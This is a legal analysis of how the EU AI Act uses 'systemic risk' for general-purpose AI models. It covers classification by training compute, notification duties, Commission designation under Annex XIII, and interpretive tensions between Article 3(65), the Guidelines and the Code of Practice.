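# Model classification and risk assessment in the EU AI Act's use of systemic risk

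## One phrase with two legal jobs

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which include the large language models of OpenAI, Google and Mistral. The phrase "systemic risk" recurs throughout the chapter, where it has two legal functions.

In Article 51 of the EU AI Act, "systemic risk" is part of the name of a legal status. A model becomes a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if it meets either of two conditions. The status has no degrees, so the provider of a model that barely qualifies has the same duties as the provider of one that far exceeds the conditions.

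Among other duties, Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a model classified as having systemic risk to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". The noun is plural here. One model may give rise to several such risks, some more likely or more severe than others, and the provider must identify and reduce those that are present.

The phrase does both jobs in Article 55(1)(b), which requires the provider to look for possible systemic risks that may stem from the development, marketing or use of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". If the phrase meant the same thing both times, the duty would be nearly circular, because the provider would be looking for the possible presence of something already stated in the model's legal name. The sentence makes sense if the closing words are a label for the model's legal status. The drafters did not keep the two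 uses perfectly separate. Article 55(2) refers once to models "with systemic risks", in the plural, where the context calls for the status.

A provider can finish its assessment, find every systemic risk acceptable, and still have a model classified as having systemic risk, because classification under Article 51 does not depend on the assessment's outcome.

### Models, providers and two tiers of duty

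The Act treats AI models and AI systems separately. The European Commission explains in its published answers to questions about the Act that a model is a component, which becomes a system when someone adds further parts such as a user interface. In the short European Parliament Research briefing *AI Act* (2025), Tristan Marcelin writes that the Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose, and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. This fairly describes how most models would enter the stricter tier of Chapter V. It describes their obligations afterwards less well, because the main duty in that tier concerns risks. The Act's better-known category of "high-risk AI systems", which covers uses such as border control, is separate from systemic risk. It belongs to another chapter and has its own conditions.

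Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different downstream systems or applications. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Because "significant generality" is hard to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ("the Guidelines") include a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic calculations of computer arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The rule is not conclusive. For example, a model trained with ten times that amount of computation is not a general-purpose AI model if it can only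 transcribe speech.

The provider is the company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This definition applies whether or not the provider charges for the model, and wherever it has its headquarters.

Chapter V sets two tiers of obligations for providers, and the lower tier applies to all of them. Article 53 requires them to keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 also requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

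The upper tier applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and it comes on top of the lower one. These providers must notify the Commission of the model under Article 52. Article 55 then adds four things:

- evaluating the model, which includes adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assessing and mitigating possible systemic risks, including their sources;
- tracking and reporting serious incidents;
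- adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The status also removes exemptions for free and open-source models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Guidelines, their providers may be exempt from some of the documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative, but only if the model does not have systemic risk.

The Commission alone enforces Chapter V, through its AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. Under Article 3(47), any reference in the Act to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission. The tiers already have practical effects. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions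 about Article 55.

### The definitions

Definitions in Article 3 of the EU AI Act bear on both functions of the phrase. Point (2) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Because both vary by degree, the systemic risks in Article 55 can be greater or smaller, even though that article has no scale for them. Point (64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the ...". This definition compares models with one another and does not involve harm.

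Point (65) defines systemic risk itself, in one long sentence with several elements:

1. There is a risk, which on an ordinary reading brings in the probability and severity of harm from point (2).
2. The risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. A danger that much weaker models create just as readily is hard to fit under this element.
3. The risk has a significant impact on the Union market.
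4. That impact has one of two causes. One is reach, roughly how widely a model is used. The other is negative effects, actual or reasonably foreseeable, on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
5. There is potential for spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the line that runs from the model's provider through the companies that build products on it to the people who use those products. If a hospital's note-taking tool and a bank's chat assistant both run on one model, a weakness in the model can turn up in both.

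In the definition of systemic risk, "their reach" could refer to the models or to their capabilities, and the words about spreading across the value chain could describe the risk as a whole or only the negative effects. Some readers also give one element more weight than the others. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice, the independent experts who chaired the chapter's drafting call the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition.

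High-impact capabilities link the status to the duty. They are part of the definition of systemic risk and also the first of the two conditions for the status in Article 51(1). But that condition covers only part of the definition. A model meets it by having the capabilities, and the condition does not require evidence of market impact, reach, foreseeable harm or spread along the value chain, although a provider may contest the result under Article 52. The second condition is a Commission decision that a model has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the first, taking into account criteria in an annex to the Act, so impact can count as an alternative to capabilities.

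The Commission's descriptions do not always preserve the distinction. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's Guidelines describe such models as presumed to be "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which is a sound inference because high-impact capabilities are enough for that status. The Commission's summary page, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, says more loosely that the same models "are presumed to pose systemic risk". That is a claim about danger, and it needs the further premise that any model with frontier capabilities brings a risk that satisfies the rest of Article 3(65). This premise may well be true of most such models, but it is not in Article 51(2).

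### The standing of the Act, the Guidelines and the Code

Three texts with very different legal force govern the subject. The Act is a regulation, so it binds providers directly throughout the Union. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret it authoritatively. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed much of the regime for high-risk systems but left the three definitions and Articles 51 to 55 unchanged.

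The Commission's Guidelines of 18 July 2025 set out how it reads the Act. They do not bind providers, but the Commission undertakes in them to base its enforcement on that reading, while still assessing each case on its specifics. A provider that disagrees with the reading can still expect the Commission to apply it until the Court rules that it is wrong. For most companies, this will probably matter more than the Guidelines' non-binding status. The Commission may amend or withdraw the Guidelines, for instance after a ruling of the Court.

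Independent experts drafted the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter ("the Code") covers only models with systemic risk and gives their providers a way to show that they comply with Article 55. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Signatories commit to identifying a model's systemic risks, including four that are compulsory for all signatories, then analysing each risk and deciding whether it is acceptable. They decide this partly by using "systemic risk tiers", which give the Code an explicit gradation of risk that Article 55 lacks.

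The Commission and the AI Board, a body of Member State representatives, have confirmed that the Code of Practice is adequate for demonstrating compliance. But the Code's opening objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A signatory could in principle keep every commitment and still breach Article 55.

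Harmonised standards are technical standards that the European standardisation organisations adopt at the Commission's request. Under Article 55(2), a provider that complies with one enjoys a presumption of conformity for the obligations the standard covers, which means the regulator must start by assuming that the provider meets them. Codes of practice carry no such presumption, and providers may rely on them only until a harmonised standard is published.

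Signing still has advantages. The European Commission says it will focus on monitoring whether signatories keep their commitments, and may count those commitments in their favour when setting fines. Providers that do not sign must show compliance by other adequate means. The Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

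The Guidelines are out of date where they describe the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through an implementing act and so give it general validity within the Union. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced the paragraph of Article 56 that contained this power, and the new paragraph omits it. The Commission must still assess whether codes cover the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and publish its view of their adequacy.

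The Code is drafted as subordinate to the Act. If there is doubt about the appendix on identifying systemic risks, signatories agree to interpret it in light of Articles 3(2) and 3(65), and to read the whole chapter in line with any guidance from the AI Office. So the statutory definition should control the Code's list of risks, at least where the list is unclear.

The division of work between the Guidelines and the Code also matches the phrase's two functions. According to the European Commission's summary, the Guidelines clarify who must comply and the Code helps clarify what they must do. For models with systemic risk, the Guidelines therefore deal mainly with the status in Article 51, while the Code takes that status as given and deals with the risks in Article 55. Neither document is meant to explain how the reasons for giving a model the status relate to the risks its provider must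 then assess.

### Timetable

The obligations in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025. Since then, the Commission has also been able to designate models as having systemic risk and rule on providers' objections to classification. Its powers to enforce the obligations, with fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

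## Classification by capability and training compute

Article 51(1)(a) of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. These capabilities must be evaluated using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks. No official decision is needed first, and according to the European Commission's Guidelines, the classification and its duties apply as soon as the model meets the condition.

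The Guidelines leave the choice of tools and benchmarks to later legislation, so in practice classification depends mostly on the presumption in Article 51(2). A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The provider can try to rebut this presumption.

The presumption in Article 51(2) does not imply that a model trained with less computation lacks high-impact capabilities. Such a model would still satisfy Article 51(1)(a) if it matched the best models. The Commission expects the level of "the most advanced models" to rise over time, whereas the 10²⁵ threshold stays fixed until the Commission amends it. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts (measures it makes itself under powers in the Act, which Parliament or the Council can block) to amend the thresholds and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators, "when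 necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art".

### Counting the calculations

For large language models of the common "dense" type, which use all their parameters on every piece of text, the Guidelines give an approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the numerical values that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token, with about two used to make a prediction and four to work back from the error and correct the parameters.

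Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is more than three times the threshold, so the presumption applies. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same data takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the presumption does not apply. The smaller model would exceed the threshold if its provider trained it on 24 trillion tokens.

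A provider may also estimate training compute from its hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. One of the Commission's examples assumes chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that rate. At that speed, training the larger model would take 10,000 chips about 84 days. The Commission accepts any method, provided that in the provider's best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may therefore have slightly exceeded the 10²⁵ threshold.

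Deciding which computation to count is harder than adding it up. The Act's preamble includes all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (European Commission, *Recital 111*). Under the Guidelines, if a provider generates 100 private samples of training text and keeps the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. The Guidelines exclude safety testing and failed experiments that contributed only to the engineers' knowledge.

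In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger "parent" model, and the computation used to train the parent is also exempt. If a company distilled the 400-billion-parameter model into the 70-billion-parameter one, the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the parent would not count towards the smaller model's total, but the computation used to generate private training text for the smaller model would.

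### Notification before training

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after its model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The second trigger usually comes first because companies allocate computing resources well ahead of a large training run. As the passage on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page explains, they can therefore know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold.

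The Commission goes further in its Guidelines. It expects providers to estimate total training compute before they start the main pre-training run, and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. If a company decides on 1 March to train the 400-billion-parameter model starting in May, its notification is due by 15 March, before there is a model to test. The developer of the smaller model does not have to notify the Commission yet, but it must track its cumulative training compute. It must keep doing so after release, because the Commission treats later training by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle.

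The notification mainly covers the model's estimated training compute, which the Commission wants to two significant figures, with an explanation of how the provider arrived at it. Providers submit this through a secure platform, EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. A provider that does not contest the classification need not describe any possible harm at this stage. The deadline is early so that the AI Office can prepare and start talking to the provider. This is especially important for open-source models, according to Recital 112, because safeguards may be harder to apply once anyone can download the model.

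The Act and the Guidelines differ somewhat on what triggers the duty to notify. Under Article 52(1), high-impact capabilities trigger it, whatever the amount of training compute. According to two footnotes in the Guidelines, only passing 10²⁵ FLOP or making a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities can trigger it until a delegated act provides otherwise. A more recent answer from the European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, is closer to the Act. It says that providers must notify when they know they are developing "one of the most advanced models", and does not mention compute.

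The difference would matter if an unusually efficient model, such as the 70-billion-parameter model at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, performed as well as the best models in its provider's own tests. The model would have the status under both the Act and the footnotes, but only the Act's wording would require the provider to notify. The Act takes precedence over the Guidelines, but the Commission would find it awkward to fine a provider for following the Commission's own published reading. The Commission could still designate the model once it learned of it.

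### From computation to capability, and from capability to risk

The compute threshold does not measure what harm a model could cause, how likely that harm is or who would suffer it. A figure of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP does not indicate whether a model is better at virology or at writing poetry. The threshold also does not account for how widely a model is used, so a model above it falls under the presumption even if only a handful of firms use it to translate manuals, while a model below it does not, even if every hospital in a country depends on it.

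Using a compute threshold to identify systemic risk relies on two inferences, that a large amount of computation produces frontier capabilities and that such capabilities bring systemic risk. Recital 111 states the second inference in a single clause, "systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities", and calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of capabilities and of the associated systemic risk. It describes compute more modestly, as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

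Most research on compute concerns the inference from training compute to capability. Even a perfect measure of capability would not establish whether a model poses systemic risk. The relative definition in Article 3(64) makes this second inference harder to justify, because the leading models would have high-impact capabilities even if every frontier model were harmless.

### Reasons for using compute

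*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives four reasons for classifying models by training compute. Research on scaling has found that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Providers can estimate training compute before development begins, which they cannot do with benchmark results. Outsiders such as cloud companies may be able to check the estimate without seeing trade secrets. Because compute is expensive, the rule applies to well-funded companies. The study concludes that compute is the best proxy available before deployment and that other metrics do worse on these criteria.

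The Commission also considers training compute practical because it combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data in one number, which providers can estimate fairly easily. It gives this reason when explaining its separate 10²³ FLOP rule of thumb for general-purpose models, but concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators use the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They advise against using it to track a fixed level of capability, because better algorithms keep lowering the computation that any given level requires.

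### Criticisms of compute

The oldest objection to compute thresholds is based on that fall in cost. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this fall as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based governance, and quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Whether the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold becomes too high or too low over time depends on its purpose. If it is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help a novice make a pathogen, it becomes too high as algorithms improve, because dangerous models can then fall below it. The threshold becomes too low if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, as Article 3(64) implies. Leading developers use better algorithms and more compute at the same time, so the most advanced models move further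 above 10²⁵ and the threshold begins to cover models well behind them.

Pressure from governments has mostly concerned the second problem. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in the MLex article *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months, which is hard to reconcile with a test meant to isolate 10 or 20.

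Reinforcement learning raises a different difficulty, because it can weaken the link between training compute and capability. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and the process strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The Guidelines count this computation because it directly contributes to updating the parameters, though they exempt the training of separate "reward models" that score the answers. However, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that the extra training that prepares a model to reason at length can use very little computation and still improve performance significantly. Two models with the same total compute can therefore differ widely in what they can do.

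Once trained, such a model also performs better if it has more computation during use, or inference. It can work through a longer chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and select one. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing threshold regimes and finds that none bases an obligation on inference compute. In its hypothetical example, a capability that would require 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more computation during inference. Even a tenfold reduction in training compute could put a frontier model below the EU's threshold. Erben and colleagues had already cited OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, as one sign that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened.

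*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including inference in any measure of performance. Building this into Article 51(2) would be difficult, because a provider cannot know before release how much inference compute its customers will use, and the same model could fall above or below the threshold depending on a setting. A better remedy is to test capabilities directly, with a generous allowance of inference compute. Article 51(1)(a) already permits this, because its condition concerns capabilities and does not limit how a model achieves them. However, there is no official set of tests. Even with one, the Commission would probably need to keep a compute figure for early notification, because a model cannot be benchmarked while it is still being planned.

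*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that a definition based only on compute may miss small AI systems deep inside critical infrastructure while catching heavily trained models that play little role in society. This objection would remain after all these repairs. It challenges the inference from capability to risk, so better benchmarks would not answer it. The criticism is right about the 10²⁵ presumption but somewhat unfair to Article 51 as a whole, which also lets the Commission designate models using criteria such as the number of users.

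### When another company modifies the model

The Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model. Under the Commission's Guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Here "systemic risk" can increase or decrease, as in Article 55, although the rule helps decide who is responsible for a model classified as having systemic risk under Article 51.

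The Commission then falls back on compute, using as an indicative criterion whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. This criterion is in paragraph 63 of the Guidelines, in the general part of section 3.2, though several cross-references mistakenly point to paragraph 60. Section 3.2.2 covers the consequences for models with systemic risk.

For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third of the original training compute is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an enormous amount for a customer to use. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the criterion at present and calls it "primarily forward-looking". But a small amount of fine-tuning can strip the safeguards from a model that anyone can download, which may change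 the risk far more than lengthy extra training in a language such as Finnish. Because the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could still treat the company that removed the safeguards as a provider, with a provider's duties, even if it used less than a third of the original compute.

If the modifying company cannot know or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, and that model has systemic risk, the criterion becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Oddly, this means that a company that uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify the 400-billion-parameter model exceeds the criterion only if it cannot determine the original figure.

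Under section 3.2.2, a company becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk if it modifies a model that already has that status and the modification is large enough to make the company a provider. The Commission presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how so large a modification would change the systemic risk. The company's Article 53 duties cover only its own changes and the data used for them, but section 3.2.2 sets no such limit on its Article 55 duties.

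A modification can also give a model systemic-risk status for the first time, a case that section 3.2.2 does not cover. Suppose a company uses 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the 70-billion-parameter model further. That is more than a third of the original 6.3 × 10²⁴, so the company becomes a provider. Under the annex to the Guidelines, providers should include the computation behind any existing model weights (the learned parameters) that they build into a new model. The total is therefore 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the ordinary presumption in Article 51(2) applies.

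### The threshold and the list in December 2026

The consolidated text of the EU AI Act as at 27 July 2026 still sets the training-compute threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission does not appear to have changed it by delegated act since. The Commission does not appear to have added any benchmarks or indicators either, so compute remains the only quantitative test in force for high-impact capabilities.

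The Commission seems to have chosen to delay. In July 2025 it was planning to brief governments that September on an update, as Bertuzzi reported at the time. The following February, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described an internal document that moved the criteria for giving models the status down the Commission's list of priorities for the year. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a new threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Article 51(3) gives critics only limited legal leverage, because it says the Commission "shall" act only "when necessary". The Commission already has material to work from, including a proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities and another for judging modified models by changes in their behaviour, both from the same series of expert studies as the one by Erben and colleagues.

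Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and to keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. It sets no deadline, and by early December 2026 the Commission appears not to have published a list. Mätzler reported that in August the AI Office sent additional questions to the providers of models with systemic risk, so it must have at least a working view of which models belong on the list.

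A model acquires systemic-risk status by meeting the condition, whether or not it appears on a list. But the lack of a list causes trouble for companies that modify other people's models. The original model's status can determine whether these companies must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55, and which threshold they should use when the original model's training compute is secret. Without a list, they have to ask the original model's provider or make their own estimate.

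## Designation by the Commission and the problem of equivalent impact

The Commission also "may designate" a general-purpose AI model "as presenting systemic risks" under Article 52(4), on the basis of criteria in Annex XIII (*Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, ai-act-law.eu). Article 51(1)(b) requires the Commission to find that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)", the provision on high-impact capabilities. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support enforcement of the Act.

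The word "may" makes designation optional for the Commission, whereas models with high-impact capabilities acquire systemic-risk status without a Commission decision. Designation also does not require a minimum amount of training compute. According to the European Commission, it accounts for models that may pose systemic risks without meeting the compute threshold.

### When the duties begin

The Guidelines use "designation" for two decisions with different effects. Under Article 52(4), the Commission gives systemic-risk status to a model that did not have it before. Under Article 52(1), it can also designate a model that already met the high-impact capabilities condition but whose provider failed to notify the Commission. This confirms a status the model already had.

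According to the European Commission, a provider must comply once it learns that the Commission has designated its model for equivalent capabilities or impact. A provider that failed to notify, however, should have been complying since its model met the condition in Article 51(1)(a).

Suppose a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP on 1 March 2027, its provider does not notify the Commission, and the Commission designates the model on 1 October. The provider is then seven months late with its Article 55 duties, and the Commission may also fine it for failing to notify. If the Commission instead designates a smaller model on 1 October because of its impact, that model's provider has broken no rule. But the Guidelines give the provider no grace period, even if millions of people already use the model. The provider can request a reassessment six months after designation at the earliest.

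A provider has no duty to tell the Commission that its model may have an equivalent impact, so the Commission or the scientific panel must find such models themselves.

### The criteria in Annex XIII

Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* page reproduces, has seven criteria:

- **(a)** The number of parameters.
- **(b)** The quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens.
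- **(c)** Training compute, either in FLOP or inferred from the cost, duration or energy consumption of training.
- **(d)** The kinds of input and output that the model handles, such as text or images. This includes the state of the art for each kind, and specific types of data such as "biological sequences".
- **(e)** Benchmarks and other evaluations of capability. Relevant points include how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to.
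- **(f)** Whether the model has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach. The law presumes that it does once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union have access to it.
- **(g)** The number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no figure.

The Commission must take these criteria into account, but they have no set weights or minimum scores. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment". The Commission can also update the criteria by delegated act.

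For a dense language model, the first three criteria overlap heavily, since training compute depends on the number of parameters and training tokens. A model below 10²⁵ FLOP will rarely stand out on any of them, so a designation would probably rest on the other four. None of the seven directly concerns the probability or severity of harm. The mention of biological sequences comes closest, because it singles out a type of data with an obvious dangerous use.

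The presumption about business users is weaker than the one about compute, under which a model is presumed to meet a condition that is sufficient for systemic-risk status. If a model has 10,000 business users, the law presumes only that it has a high market impact, which is one factor in a designation that the Commission may choose not to make. That impact may also fall short of "equivalent", because under Recital 111 the comparison is with models "captured by the set threshold", and the leading models above 10²⁵ FLOP probably have far more than 10,000 business users in the EU.

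*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) is an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre on how the Commission could measure a model's reach. It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with the model. It proposes that companies offering access to models report monthly user counts for each one, and that the regulator add up these counts. It tentatively suggests that reach would become relevant in the millions of users.

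The study also shows why a count of business customers can mislead. One customer may be a researcher running a few experiments, while another may run an app through which a million people use the model. Public figures such as downloads do not measure use, and surveys fail because people often do not know which model they are using. The annex's word "registered" is also a problem for open models, because a company that downloads one and runs it on its own servers may never register with anybody.

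### The puzzle

Take the 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section, which is below the compute threshold. Suppose that its capabilities are well behind those of the best models, but that it is cheap and 20,000 businesses in the EU use it for customer service. Several million people talk to it every month. If the Commission designates it for its reach alone, the following argument seems to leave its provider with no systemic risk to assess:

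1. The Commission may designate a model for an impact equivalent to that of high-impact capabilities, even if the model lacks those capabilities.
2. Reach alone can establish such an impact.
3. Under Article 3(65), systemic risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
4. A model that lacks high-impact capabilities cannot give rise to a risk that is specific to them.
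5. The provider's duty under Article 55(1)(b) is to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and no others.

The wording of Article 51(1)(b) supports the first premise, although it is poorly drafted. It refers to an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a), but point (a) describes only capabilities. The sensible reading is that the model must affect the Union about as much as a model with high-impact capabilities would. If designation always required equivalent capabilities, the words "or an impact" would be pointless.

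The premise about reach is less secure. In its overall assessment, the Commission could count reach only when a model also has fairly strong capabilities. That would avoid the puzzle in practice, but the Act does not require the Commission to do this.

The Commission has adopted the reasoning in the third and fourth premises. Under paragraph 34 of the Guidelines, a provider can show that its model presents no systemic risks by showing that it lacks high-impact capabilities, "because" systemic risks are specific to such capabilities. Yet under paragraph 42, the Commission may still designate a model after accepting such an argument. It could agree in March that a model presents no systemic risks and designate it in September "as presenting systemic risks", even if its capabilities had not changed.

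The problem also arises with the harms that wide use might cause, which Röttger and colleagues argue come mainly from bias. A chat assistant might lean towards one side whenever users ask about a political issue, repeat gender stereotypes in the stories it writes, or give misleading answers about climate change. Each conversation matters little, but across millions of users the effects could shift public opinion. The study stresses that any reasonably capable language model can cause such harm. This gives regulators a good reason to look beyond the frontier, but it also makes these risks hard to describe as "specific to" frontier capabilities. The study does not resolve this difficulty when it calls the use of reach legally feasible.

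Even if the argument succeeds, designation would have some effect. The provider would still have to protect the model against cyberattack and report serious incidents. It would also have to look for "possible" systemic risks, a duty that can apply even when there are none. But it would be odd for the Commission to designate a model because of its reach if the provider could then leave every harm caused by that reach out of its risk assessment.

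### Possible ways out

One solution is to read Article 3(65) as a statement about general-purpose models as a class. The definition uses the plural "models", so it could identify kinds of risk that arise from frontier capabilities in general, such as help with making biological weapons, whichever model later poses them. A model somewhat behind the frontier could then pose a systemic risk, though perhaps a smaller one. This reading also remains workable as AI progresses. When better models appear, last year's best model may no longer have high-impact capabilities, but it is still as useful to a weapon-maker as before.

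The class reading conflicts with paragraph 34 of the Guidelines, under which one model's lack of high-impact capabilities implies that this model presents no systemic risks. It also fits bias badly, because much weaker models show bias too. A court would have to read "specific to" more loosely, such as "characteristic of" or "made worse by". Recital 110, quoted by Röttger and colleagues, gives some support for this looser reading, since it states that systemic risks increase with both "model capabilities and model reach".

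Designation could also be a legal fiction, in which the law treats something as true for a particular purpose whether or not it is. The customer-service model would count as having high-impact capabilities because the Commission had found its impact equivalent. The word "equivalent" suggests this reading, as does Article 52(5), under which the Commission may reassess whether a designated model "can still be considered to present systemic risks".

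The legal fiction that a designated model has frontier capabilities explains the model's status more easily than it explains what the provider must assess. A provider relying on that fiction alone would test for dangerous abilities, find none and stop. Its assessment would cover political bias only if the fiction also changed which risks count as systemic, and no provision of the Act expressly does that. Because breaches can lead to large fines, a court might hesitate to extend the duty by implication.

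The third possibility is to rely on recital 111. In the text published by the European Commission, a model should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Reach is a separate ground here, so a model could qualify without high-impact capabilities. However, the same sentence begins by attributing systemic risks to high capabilities. The Court of Justice also uses recitals only to interpret the articles of an EU law, and recitals cannot override them. Under Article 3(65), reach is one possible cause of a significant market impact, but the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities.

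The class reading probably works best when a model has dangerous capabilities but falls short of the frontier overall. For a weak model with very wide reach, a court would have to combine that reading with recitals 110 and 111 and interpret "specific to" loosely. This stretches the definition, but interpreting the phrase strictly deprives "or an impact" in Article 51(1)(b) of most of its purpose. Amending Article 3(65) would be a cleaner solution than either interpretation.

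### What the Commission has said about models below the threshold

The Commission's answers to questions about the Act are broader than paragraph 34 of the Guidelines. A spring 2025 version of its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact". It cites Article 3(65), although the equivalent-impact wording comes from Article 51. It adds that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding". Scaffolding is software built around a model, for example to give it tools or let it work through a task in many steps.

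On this view, a widely used model can pose a systemic risk without frontier capabilities, so there is no puzzle. But the answers do not explain how this fits the words "specific to", and they predate the Guidelines, in which the Commission describes systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models.

In an earlier version of the answers, from late 2024, the European Commission cited recital 110 and gave harmful discrimination and disinformation "at scale" as examples of systemic risk. The later version omits these two but keeps the examples about weapons and loss of control. The omission may be only an editorial change, since the recital has not changed. However, a provider would most need the omitted examples if the Commission designated its model because of its reach.

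### ESM3

ESM3, a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale, raises the problem in a different form, because the case for designating it depends on what it can do in biology. A user supplies what is known about a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and biological function, and the model fills in the rest. This lets users design new proteins step by step. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, but the versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through the company's own service, which filters for safety.

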